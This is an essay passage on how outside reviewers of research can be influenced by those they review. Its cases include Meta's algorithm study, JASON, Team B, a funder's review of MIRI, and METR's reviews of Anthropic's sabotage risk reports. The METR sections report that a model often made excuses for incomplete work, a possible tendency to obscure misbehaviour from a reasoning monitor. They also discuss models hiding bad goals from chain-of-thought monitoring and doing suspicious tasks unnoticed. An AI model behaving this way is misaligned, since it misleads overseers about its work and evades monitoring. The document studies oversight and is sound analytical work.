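One of the first four papers was criticized a year later. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) compared users who kept Facebook's normal algorithm with users whose feeds were switched to show the newest posts first. Untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of what people saw with the algorithm, which seemed to show that it protected users from misinformation.

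But the algorithm was not in its normal state. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the 2023 paper did not report them. Using a different dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until March.

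The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the changes could have affected roughly the last 50 of its 90 days. If the changes cut the untrustworthy share by 24% over those days and did not affect the newest-first feed, the ordinary algorithm's advantage without them would have been about 32% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

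The original team replied that their results compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm in use at the time, that their paper had acknowledged a different algorithm might give different results, and that their overall conclusions stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced the changes but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta told the editor it had been forthcoming.

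Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the election gave it another obvious reason to make them. But the academics had committed to a plan in advance, while Meta could still change what they were studying. The director could likewise give reviewers a detector that her staff had tuned for the review. Outside evaluators of AI models also depend on the developer to tell them which version they are testing. Even Bagchi and colleagues needed data supplied by Meta, from a collection it has not updated since 2022.

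### Industry ties in social media research

Most social media research has no appointed observer. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but readers could see a tie in only 20%. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

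The ties were concentrated in a small group. Only 21% of the authors had any, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration. But nearly everyone who had published six or more of the articles had a tie. Editors with recent industry ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and about 30% of the few reviewers whose names were public had such ties. A journal that looks for the most experienced reviewers in this field will therefore tend to find people who have worked with the companies.

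Company ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring to support research on users' behaviour over research on their own products. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or chose researchers whose interests already suited them. They did not test whether researchers with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies on the same question, and a tie is not evidence that a researcher softened their conclusions. Several members of the team declare modest ties of their own, including to a research centre that has received money from Microsoft.

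### What donors could notice

The three effects of access can look alike to someone who sees only the reviews. Suppose the director has ten possible reviewers, four of whom would call her agenda badly flawed if they saw everything and had nothing to lose. If two of the four soften their reviews, donors see eight favourable reviews out of ten. If all ten are honest but the director invites back only the six who were favourable, next year's donors see six out of six. If she leaves out the appendix, all ten may honestly approve.

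A back-check could catch the softened reviews. Donors could detect the exclusions by asking who reviewed the agenda last year and why they no longer do. But comparing the reviews with the files the reviewers received would not reveal the missing appendix, so donors would also need to know what the reviewers asked to see and were refused. In Meta's case, the public learned about the missing network data because Wagner could follow the project from the inside and publish what he found.

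## Outside reviews of specialised work: JASON, Team B and MIRI

Meta's academics studied a product that anyone could use, and they published what they found. Critics of secret research lack that access and can't publish their findings, and often only a few people are able to judge the work at all. The US government has had this problem with classified military questions and has tried opposite ways of choosing outside experts. JASON, a group of scientific advisers, picks its own members. Officials chose the members of Team B, a panel that challenged the CIA in 1976, because they already disagreed with the agency. In the best-documented outside review of an AI safety agenda, a funder picked the reviewers before deciding how much to give.

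### Scientists who choose their own colleagues

JASON has advised the US government since about 1960. In *JASON past, present, and future*, Finkbeiner (2011) calls it an autonomous group of academics. Federal agencies bring it technical problems, and its members work on them together for six weeks or more each summer in La Jolla, California.

According to *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002), JASON members needed significant research achievements, a tenured post at a research university and enough free time for the summer session. Existing members decided who qualified. A sponsor therefore couldn't add a friend or remove a critic, and members who lost the work would still have their university jobs.

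Some of JASON's advice must have been unwelcome. In 1997, it questioned whether the government would finish mapping the human genome by its 2005 deadline. By 2002, some of its findings conflicted with the Bush administration's positions on missile defence and nuclear testing. But most of its reports were classified, so outsiders can't tell how often it disappointed a sponsor or how often it was right.

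### The break with DARPA

JASON's main sponsor was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) recounts that in late 2001 DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON's members decided that the three did not meet their standards and refused, and DARPA then cancelled the contract.

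DARPA's spokespeople said JASON was still too focused on physics after the Cold War, when the agency needed advice on information technology. Members replied that nearly 40% of them had doctorates in other fields and that JASON had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. Several thought DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda. DARPA's motive remains unclear because its director declined to comment.

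Both complaints could be fair. A sponsor that names three members of a panel has begun to pick its own critics. But a group in which about 60% of members were physicists was an odd choice for advice on information technology, and its rule about tenure excluded engineers at the companies building that technology. Self-selection protects a panel from its sponsor's preferences, but members can still follow their own, and if they share a blind spot, they may keep electing people who share it.

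The refusal was expensive because DARPA paid JASON $1.5 million a year, and money from other agencies also passed through the Pentagon contract, for a total budget of about $3.5 million. JASON had many clients, which in DeAngelo's model should make a reviewer harder to sway, but one client could hold up the money from all of them. Puzzanghera reports that the dispute delayed several projects, including some on counterterrorism.

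JASON found another sponsor within months. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reports that it signed a $3.3 million contract on 10 May with the Pentagon office that oversees DARPA. JASON kept control of its membership. It also had unusual support, since a congressman had asked two House committees to restore its funding and the White House science adviser had publicly praised it. Three reviewers dropped by a closed group would be unlikely to get the same help.

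### The lost contract of 2019

The Pentagon broke with JASON again in March 2019, this time without a dispute over members. It cancelled its plans for a new long-term contract, at first without explanation, and offered the group a single study instead (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) adds that other contractors would be able to bid for such studies.

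Paying JASON for one study at a time would have made it more dependent on its funder, even though it could still have chosen its own members. An adviser with a five-year contract can write a harsh report in the first year and still have work in the second, but one who must win each study separately has to consider how each report will affect the chance of getting the next, much like the director's reviewer who hopes for access next year.

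A different client rescued JASON this time. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, told a congressional hearing that she valued the group's reports. According to Defense Daily, the NNSA then hired JASON for three studies under a $5 million deal, including one on how the plutonium in warheads ages. It later extended the deal for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* also credits Congress with intervening.

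By 2026, JASON had about 70 members and was again working under a Pentagon contract. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* reproduces a notice from May in which the Pentagon looked for an organisation to manage the group after the contract with MITRE, a nonprofit, expired on 27 August. The Pentagon planned to consider only research centres with close ties to government or universities, because it wanted unbiased research. The manager arranges meetings, payments and secure rooms, but choosing members is not among the duties listed in the notice.

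JASON's history supports letting reviewers choose their successors, but only as one protection among several. Its members had other jobs, and when a sponsor withdrew, other agencies and Congress wanted the group to survive. It could also recruit from every science department in the country. The director's field is much smaller, so a panel that elects its own members might elect her friends.

### Team B, chosen to disagree

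Team B's members were chosen for their opinions. Critics had complained for years that the CIA's estimates understated the threat from Soviet nuclear forces. They had some grounds, since US estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. A board of outside advisers to the president wanted a rival team to study the same secret evidence. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed the next year.

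Three outside panels took part. Two examined narrower technical questions (Soviet air defences and missile accuracy) and caused much less controversy. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", examined what Soviet leaders intended to do with their weapons. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led it. Its members and advisers, including the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze, were known for taking a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did.

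Team B concluded that the CIA focused too much on counting weapons and too little on Soviet writing about how to use them. It argued that the agency therefore wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. In Team B's view, Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win such a war.

Several of the panel's more specific claims were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It described the Soviet economy as large and expanding when growth was slowing badly. Its reasoning about submarine detection was also almost impossible to disprove. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that the navy might therefore have deployed one already.

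The CIA later found that nearly all its major estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. On this question, Team B was pushing the agency further in the wrong direction. The critics had noticed a real error in the CIA's estimates from the 1960s, but the agency was no longer making it by 1976.

Pipes defended the panel in the magazine *Commentary* in 1986. He argued that its job was to make the case the CIA had neglected, so filling it with people who shared the agency's outlook would have been pointless. He also thought its main subject was Soviet intentions, and that a wrong forecast about bombers had little bearing on those. Defenders have since pointed to Warsaw Pact plans, made public only after the Cold War, that called for the early use of many nuclear weapons in a European war. Those plans support the claim that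 Soviet commanders prepared to fight a nuclear war, but they are weaker evidence that Soviet leaders expected to win one.

The Senate's intelligence committee objected in 1978 that Team B represented only one part of the range of opinion. Anyone who knew its members could have roughly guessed its conclusion, so the conclusion carried little information, like a hostile reviewer's rejection in the earlier table. Team B's members believed what they argued, and sincere dissent was more useful than a devil's advocate in Nemeth's experiments, but their sincerity did not make the panel accurate.

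Few readers could correct for this bias by checking the panel's evidence, because the report remained secret until 1992, although newspapers reported its conclusions in late 1976. Like the director's donors, the public had a strong opinion without the evidence behind it. The quieter technical panels suggest that opponents are most useful on questions where both sides can look at the same numbers, such as how accurate a missile is or how many deceptive models a detector misses.

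### A funder reviews MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was considering a large grant to MIRI. MIRI had not yet adopted its policy of keeping most results internal, but its work was so unlike ordinary computer science that the funder and others in the effective altruism movement had found it hard to assess.

MIRI's main agenda, Agent Foundations, aimed to describe good reasoning mathematically. Much of it concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of pi might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance, but standard probability theory requires a perfect reasoner to be certain of the answer, because it follows from the definition of pi. The agenda also covered how a computer system could reason reliably about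 systems like itself.

MIRI chose and submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, though Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff. This would show what an additional researcher might contribute, and it would avoid older work that MIRI had done with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's technical advisers.

The funder chose the reviewers:

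- Four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the four written papers, with two of them reading each paper in detail.
- Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers. Three papers had two external reviewers each, and the remaining paper had one because suitable people were so hard to find. (That makes seven places for eight people, so two of them may have shared a review.)
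- Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked to MIRI's staff many times.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email in which the funder's Nick Beckstead explained that the two groups would answer different questions. The outsiders would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they improved understanding of reasoning. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more of them would reduce the risk from AI. A professor with no interest in AI safety could therefore review a proof without having to decide whether it might help reduce that risk.

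Reviewers wrote their reports before the advisers and the funder's staff met for a day to discuss them, so each adviser could record an opinion before hearing the others'. The funder later published the external reviews of the three finished papers without the reviewers' names, along with reviews of the same papers by the three advisers who gave permission. MIRI's staff read the funder's account before publication, and MIRI published a reply, but the account remained severe.

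### Nontrivial but unimpressive

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Its advisers thought the total output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, so that condition now looks much closer to being met than in 2016.

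A paper presenting software that lets a formal logical system reason about its own proofs, to a chosen depth, received a much more favourable external review. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the reviewer calls the results an important milestone and estimates that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

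Two advisers who knew about AI risk read the same paper. Both said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit, and both doubted that future AI systems would face the problem it addressed. One still thought it about as promising as other proposed safety research, while the other thought it less promising. The person best able to judge the paper's logic was not asked about AI risk. A single reviewer of either kind would have given the funder a misleadingly simple answer.

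An external reviewer of another paper, on learning from answers that may arrive after long delays, found several gaps in the proof of its main theorem. In one, the argument treated a random quantity as fixed, an error the reviewer could notice without sharing MIRI's view of AI. The reviewer concluded that nobody could yet rely on the result, though it could probably be repaired. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

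Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant of $500,000. Full support would have been about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Its reasons for giving something included its uncertainty about its own assessment, MIRI's early role in drawing attention to AI risk, and the value of having researchers with unusual approaches.

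Part of the grant was to thank MIRI for participating in the review, on which its senior staff had spent a great deal of time. Such a payment removes one obstacle to independent review, because a group that expects harsh criticism has less reason to refuse if it will be paid for its time anyway. But the payment has to be the same whatever the verdict, and here the funder included it in a grant that also depended on the verdict.

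### MIRI's forecast

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict their results. Soares estimated the probability that external reviewers would find each paper good, middling or bad. The table compares those forecasts with the reviews.

| Paper | Forecast: good / middling / bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| A logical system that reasons about its own proofs | 10% / 65% / 25% | The one external reviewer was very favourable |
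| Probabilities that respect logical relationships | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither external reviewer was excited |
| Learning from delayed answers | 8% / 57% / 35% | One found gaps in the proof, and the other thought it added very little |
| A theory of approximate prediction (unfinished draft) | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews |

The first paper had one external review and the others had two each, so these numbers imply 1.16 "good" reviews out of seven. The first paper got a "good" review, and the very mixed reviews of the unfinished draft may have included another. The forecast was about right overall, though it was wrong about which paper would do badly and didn't include the gaps in the proof.

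MIRI also explained in advance why reviewers might be unimpressed. Soares expected them to find the mathematics correct but not to see what problem it was meant to solve. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the ideas most useful for a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, so anyone who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think them obvious. On this view, a difficult proof is often a sign that researchers are still confused.

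If that is right, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence against the agenda. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed by a sound agenda of this kind 85% of the time and by a flawed one 95% of the time. One unimpressed reviewer should lower a donor's confidence that the agenda is sound only from 50% to 47%.

But a correct forecast doesn't show that the explanation behind it is right. MIRI had already received peer reviews from a conference, and Soares wrote that he expected similar ones by default. A group with a weak agenda could have read the same reviews and made the same forecast. Yudkowsky's argument also protects almost any agenda from outside criticism, because reviewers' admiration would count in the agenda's favour but their indifference would barely count against it.

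A more useful forecast is of an event that should happen if the agenda is sound and probably wouldn't otherwise. Soares came close when he gave a 70% chance that Christiano would think two of the papers together were real progress on logical uncertainty. Soares agreed with a reviewer that neither paper was very compelling alone, but MIRI was interested in the conflict between the obvious method in one and the obvious method in the other. That puzzle led to its next result. A reviewer assigned only one of the papers would have struggled to see the conflict.

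MIRI also offered a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another, which it expected to get better reviews. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" from an external reviewer, but the funder did not send it out. The restrictions on what reviewers read may therefore have made MIRI's output look somewhat worse than it was, whereas the usual worry is that a group that selects its own material will make its work look better.

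### The result that stayed secret

The next result, called logical induction, was already part of the review. It gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and the probabilities improve as more proofs become known. MIRI considered it more impressive than its earlier work. No external reviewer saw it, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review for Open Philanthropy.

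The one confidential result had only two reviewers, both of whom worked for or advised the funder and already took AI risk seriously. Confidentiality led to this choice of reviewers without anyone needing to prefer friendly critics, because a group naturally shares a secret with as few people as possible and with people it already trusts.

The secrecy may have hurt MIRI. The funder wrote that it would remain substantially uncertain about logical induction until MIRI had written it up. If external reviewers had seen the work in 2016 and liked it, MIRI might have received more money a year earlier. A group with good work has reason to show it to outside reviewers, but donors can't safely assume that a group is hiding an embarrassment like the 31 misses whenever it withholds something from them.

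### One very positive review

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the earlier grant and not far below the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had refused to give in 2016. It also made the decision sooner than it had planned.

The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer but said the researcher was interested in AI safety and that at least one of its close advisers and the machine learning community in general considered the researcher outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with similar qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's research.

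The favourable reading is that the funder had finally found the right expert and was right to change its mind, given better evidence about stronger work. In 2016, the external reviewers knew the mathematics and the advisers knew the safety arguments, but the funder had struggled to judge the technical quality of the work. The new reviewer knew both the mathematics and the safety arguments, and was reading a finished result that no external reviewer had seen before.

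On the other reading, the funder kept looking until a reviewer liked the agenda. Even a flawed agenda is more likely to find an admirer when more people review it. This could happen even if the funder didn't want flattery, as long as it treated a lukewarm review as a reason to keep looking and an enthusiastic one as a reason to act.

How much this matters depends on how many comparable experts had been unimpressed. Suppose experts judge independently, and each has a 50% chance of being enthusiastic about a sound agenda and a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about a flawed one. If the funder starts out 50% confident that the agenda is sound and asks only one expert, her enthusiasm should raise its confidence to 83%. If one equally qualified expert had already been lukewarm, the funder's confidence should rise to only 74%. If four had been, it should fall to 32%.

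Open Philanthropy did not report that number. Its statement that it had found nobody comparable who was as excited could mean that several such people had read the work and were unimpressed, or that hardly any such people existed. The advisers' doubts in 2016 are some evidence here, but the advisers had mostly reviewed other papers, so their doubts can't simply be counted as earlier cases of this work failing to impress.

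In 2016, Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew the grant then, it expected to need a stronger case that MIRI's agenda was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. Praise for logical induction answered the complaint about technical quality better than it answered the complaint about relevance. This somewhat favours the less flattering reading, although Open Philanthropy had never promised to ignore favourable evidence that came before the two years were up.

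Two of Open Philanthropy's statements suggest that it was not using the review to justify a decision it had already made. It disclosed that, on balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, which a funder seeking such a justification would have been tempted to omit. It also said that it would not normally make such a grant because of one review. The reviewer's praise mattered because Open Philanthropy already valued MIRI's distinctive perspective and history, and because it had by then made more grants in the field, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

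The funder also concluded only that there was now a stronger case for a "nontrivial chance" that MIRI's research would be extremely valuable. It could accept this without believing that the agenda was probably right, and one well-qualified enthusiast can support such a claim even if most experts disagree. The same review would be poor evidence that the agenda was likely to succeed, but a donor who heard only that an outstanding researcher had praised MIRI might not notice the difference.

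### Expertise and shared assumptions

Even in 2016, the advisers had disagreed in a way that Open Philanthropy found hard to interpret. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding. It might also have come from assumptions he shared with MIRI, whose researchers had co-written a 2015 paper with him.

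In any specialised field, the people who know the work best tend to be those who find it convincing. Suppose 100 able researchers each spend a month on an unusual agenda, and 20 find it convincing. Those 20 continue, and after five years they are the only people who know it well. A donor who then asks the leading experts will hear that the agenda is promising, even if all 20 made the same mistake. The 80 who left may have seen a flaw at once, or given up just before the agenda started to make sense.

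The advisers may also have shared assumptions that counted against MIRI. In June 2016, all four published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two other researchers. The paper set out a competing set of problems, tied closely to machine learning. The funder's staff similarly thought that safety research would probably work best when closely tied to the newest machine learning. If the advisers' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the four would count as only 1.4 independent reviewers. The advisers also had some of the motives of competitors, like the Swiss grant reviewers who may have marked down their rivals.

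The advisers belonged to the same small field as MIRI, and Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's values were particularly close to its own. These ties might have made the review gentle, though the advisers' preferred methods might have made it harsh. The review was harsh, so social closeness alone did not capture the advisers. However, they were working for the funder, and MIRI could do little to punish them.

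Soares attributed the disagreement to two questions that none of the papers could settle. One was how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. The other was whether basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. Careful reviewers who differed on these questions could agree that a proof was correct but disagree about whether to fund more work like it.

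When a report separates such premises from the technical findings, donors can decide whose expertise applies to each. They can rely on a logician to assess a gap in a proof, and on test results for the detector's 31 misses. When the question is whether deep learning will lead to dangerous AI soon, they might want opinions from people who reject the agenda as well as from those who have spent years on it.

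To test whether an expert's enthusiasm comes from understanding, they can also ask for the argument that produced it and show that argument to the sceptics. If the expert has seen something the sceptics missed, at least some of them should change their minds. But Soares wrote that the reasoning behind MIRI's mathematical intuitions was very hard to convey, and he hoped people would find the intuitions easier to judge once MIRI had a record of solving problems or failing to.

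## Outside reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

MIRI wanted Open Philanthropy's money, which gave it a reason to let critics see its work. The companies that build the most advanced AI models don't need a charity's grants, and they decide which outsiders can see their unpublished work.

Much of the public evidence about reviews on those terms comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models and investigated an incident at OpenAI. It also published the terms it worked under and many of the criticisms it dropped between drafts, which confidential reviewers seldom do.

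### What METR accepts from developers

METR gets most of its income from foundations and individual donors, and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But the companies give it a lot of free access to their models, which it needs for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

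A developer that disliked a review could therefore not cut METR's pay, but it could end METR's free use of its models or deny METR access to its next one. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In DeAngelo's model, having several clients makes a reviewer harder to sway. That protection is weaker for METR, because it could hardly study the most advanced models if even two of these five companies denied it access.

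The job market also ties reviewers to developers. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that developers' safety arguments are becoming more complex, so METR needs people who might otherwise work for those developers and has to compete with them for staff. The obvious employers for a METR researcher who later wants to leave may be the companies she has reviewed.

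METR also has to keep the developers' secrets, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could tell a reviewer she is being too lenient.

### The October 2025 review

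In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the report, which made METR a hand-picked reviewer. A few METR staff had already given informal feedback on earlier drafts.

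METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was low. Anthropic had given METR the unredacted report, a critique by its own internal reviewers, and answers to follow-up questions. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its assessment relied on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

One of these assumptions concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to check for bad intentions, but a model may learn to hide them if training penalises it for writing them down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

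This is good evidence that a hand-picked reviewer can find something that matters. Even after the correction, METR's published review still lists as a significant issue that the models might hide bad goals without writing about them, and it cites the training pressure as a reason.

METR had less success in checking whether Anthropic's other answers were true. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one employee, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with Anthropic's. If one employee in ten knew of a particular misstatement and would mention it, one interview would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and ten interviews would have a 65% chance.

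A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR said both sides informally understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions. It also said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the process.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's report with the unredacted one and judged the redactions reasonable. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted information, and Anthropic did. An outsider who has read both versions can tell readers whether a redaction is justified, but readers have to trust that outsider.

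METR sorts its criticisms by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one raises real doubt about a claim but doesn't change that conclusion, and a critical one would probably change it. The published version of the review had 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft. Some of those 12 were new, and at least 11 of the original 23 were gone. METR did not publish the earlier draft, so readers can't see which issues were gone.

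### Two versions of the March 2026 review

METR published two versions of its next review, which covered Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared the report on 11 February 2026. METR asked about more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR then wrote a second review based on the revision.

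METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication. METR explains that it was still piloting the process and wants future developers to have only a right to redact. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would at least have known one was missing if Anthropic had vetoed it. But even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, who may avoid writing what she expects the company to block.

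Anthropic did not veto the review. The two sides made only one redaction, rewording a minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. METR considered the hidden information unimportant to its main conclusions.

The first version of METR's review lists 8 significant and 15 minor issues, and the second lists 6 significant and 9 minor ones. An appendix to both versions reproduces the 2 significant and 6 minor issues that METR removed after Anthropic revised its report. In both versions, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible.

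One of the significant issues deleted between the two versions concerned Anthropic's assumption that dangerous goals would mainly arise in one stage of training. METR had objected that they could also arise in other stages. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the broader claim that models trained by Anthropic's methods were unlikely to have such goals.

Another deleted issue concerned Anthropic's statement that the model had apparently never actively tried to obscure its misbehaviour from a monitor that could read its reasoning. METR replied that the model often seemed to make excuses for incomplete work, which might indicate a tendency to obscure. Whatever changes Anthropic made to its report to satisfy METR did not alter the model's behaviour. The second version no longer lists this as an issue, but it still includes METR's observation about the excuses in an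 appendix.

The second version also contains a change that is not on the list of deletions. METR first wrote that the differences in training between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor "are significant enough" that the older model's good behaviour offered no strong assurance about the newer one. It changed this to "are plausibly significant enough". METR also dropped a request for experiments to support Anthropic's view, though the passage it quoted from Anthropic's report was the same in both versions. METR explains that it edited a few issues where Anthropic had partly resolved the disagreement, but it doesn't say which ones, and this may be one of them. The change is small, and nobody could have found it from the second version alone.

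Publishing both versions helps readers less on issues where Anthropic persuaded METR in private. The second version marks two issues as resolved by correspondence. In one, METR had wanted to know why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained and METR withdrew the objection, but the public did not get the explanation, so readers have to trust that METR had a good reason.

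Anthropic privately told METR that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. METR wrote that this made it slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in other experiments. A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic could have reported only the first effect.

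### A survey with follow-up questions

In May 2026, METR published a review of a section of another Anthropic report, on whether AI models could automate scientific research and so speed up dangerous developments. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its own staff whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic questioned them again and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

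METR had already criticised this survey in March, as a minor issue, and wrote then that all five changed their answers. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR (2026), a second review of the same evidence, therefore corrects METR's earlier account as well as Anthropic's summary of the survey, which it lists as a significant issue.

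Overall, METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any important field. Anthropic again had a veto but did not use it or redact anything. Letting through a word as harsh as "inadequate" is some evidence against capture.

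This review also shows why readers shouldn't rely on severity ratings alone. METR found no critical issues, but wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would probably have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. METR's ratings depend both on whether it believes the conclusion and on how well the developer has argued for it. A donor who saw "no critical issues" in a review of the director's agenda could easily mistake it for praise of her evidence.

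Again there were two versions, but METR wrote the second before Anthropic had made the expected corrections. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) removes one significant and one minor issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey summary and add a missing word. In this version's summary, METR states that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, with a footnote about the expected correction. The original version reports a significant issue with that presentation. METR told readers to rely on the original and promised a further update if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinions.

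### Problems fixed or critics persuaded

All three reviews became milder between versions.

| METR's review | Earlier version | Later version | Did METR publish both? | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | No | Review before release; no changes |
| March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | Yes | Veto; one issue reworded |
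| May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | Yes | Veto; no redactions |

The favourable explanation is that Anthropic fixed the problems. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a claim about training, and many of the deleted issues concerned passages it had since revised. If the director's reviewers sent her 23 objections and she dealt with 11, the final review shouldn't list all 23.

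But some fixes take more work than others. Two of the minor issues that METR deleted in March were each about a sentence whose reasoning Anthropic had not explained. Anthropic could resolve either by explaining the sentence or cutting it, which would improve the report without changing the risk. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, instead of 10%. That recommendation takes money and effort to follow, and it is in both versions.

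The less favourable explanation is that Anthropic talked METR out of some objections. This need not be capture, because a reviewer should give up an objection when she hears a good answer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which gives the company's side of the October exchange, largely accepts the reviews but says that more discussion and time could have resolved some of the disagreements. The number of disagreements on the final list therefore depends partly on when the two sides stop talking.

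Even honest discussion can make a review too mild. METR pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, which could bias a survey even if nobody pressed them to change their minds. METR's own drafts have a similar problem, because a developer has more reason to dispute a reviewer's objections than her agreement.

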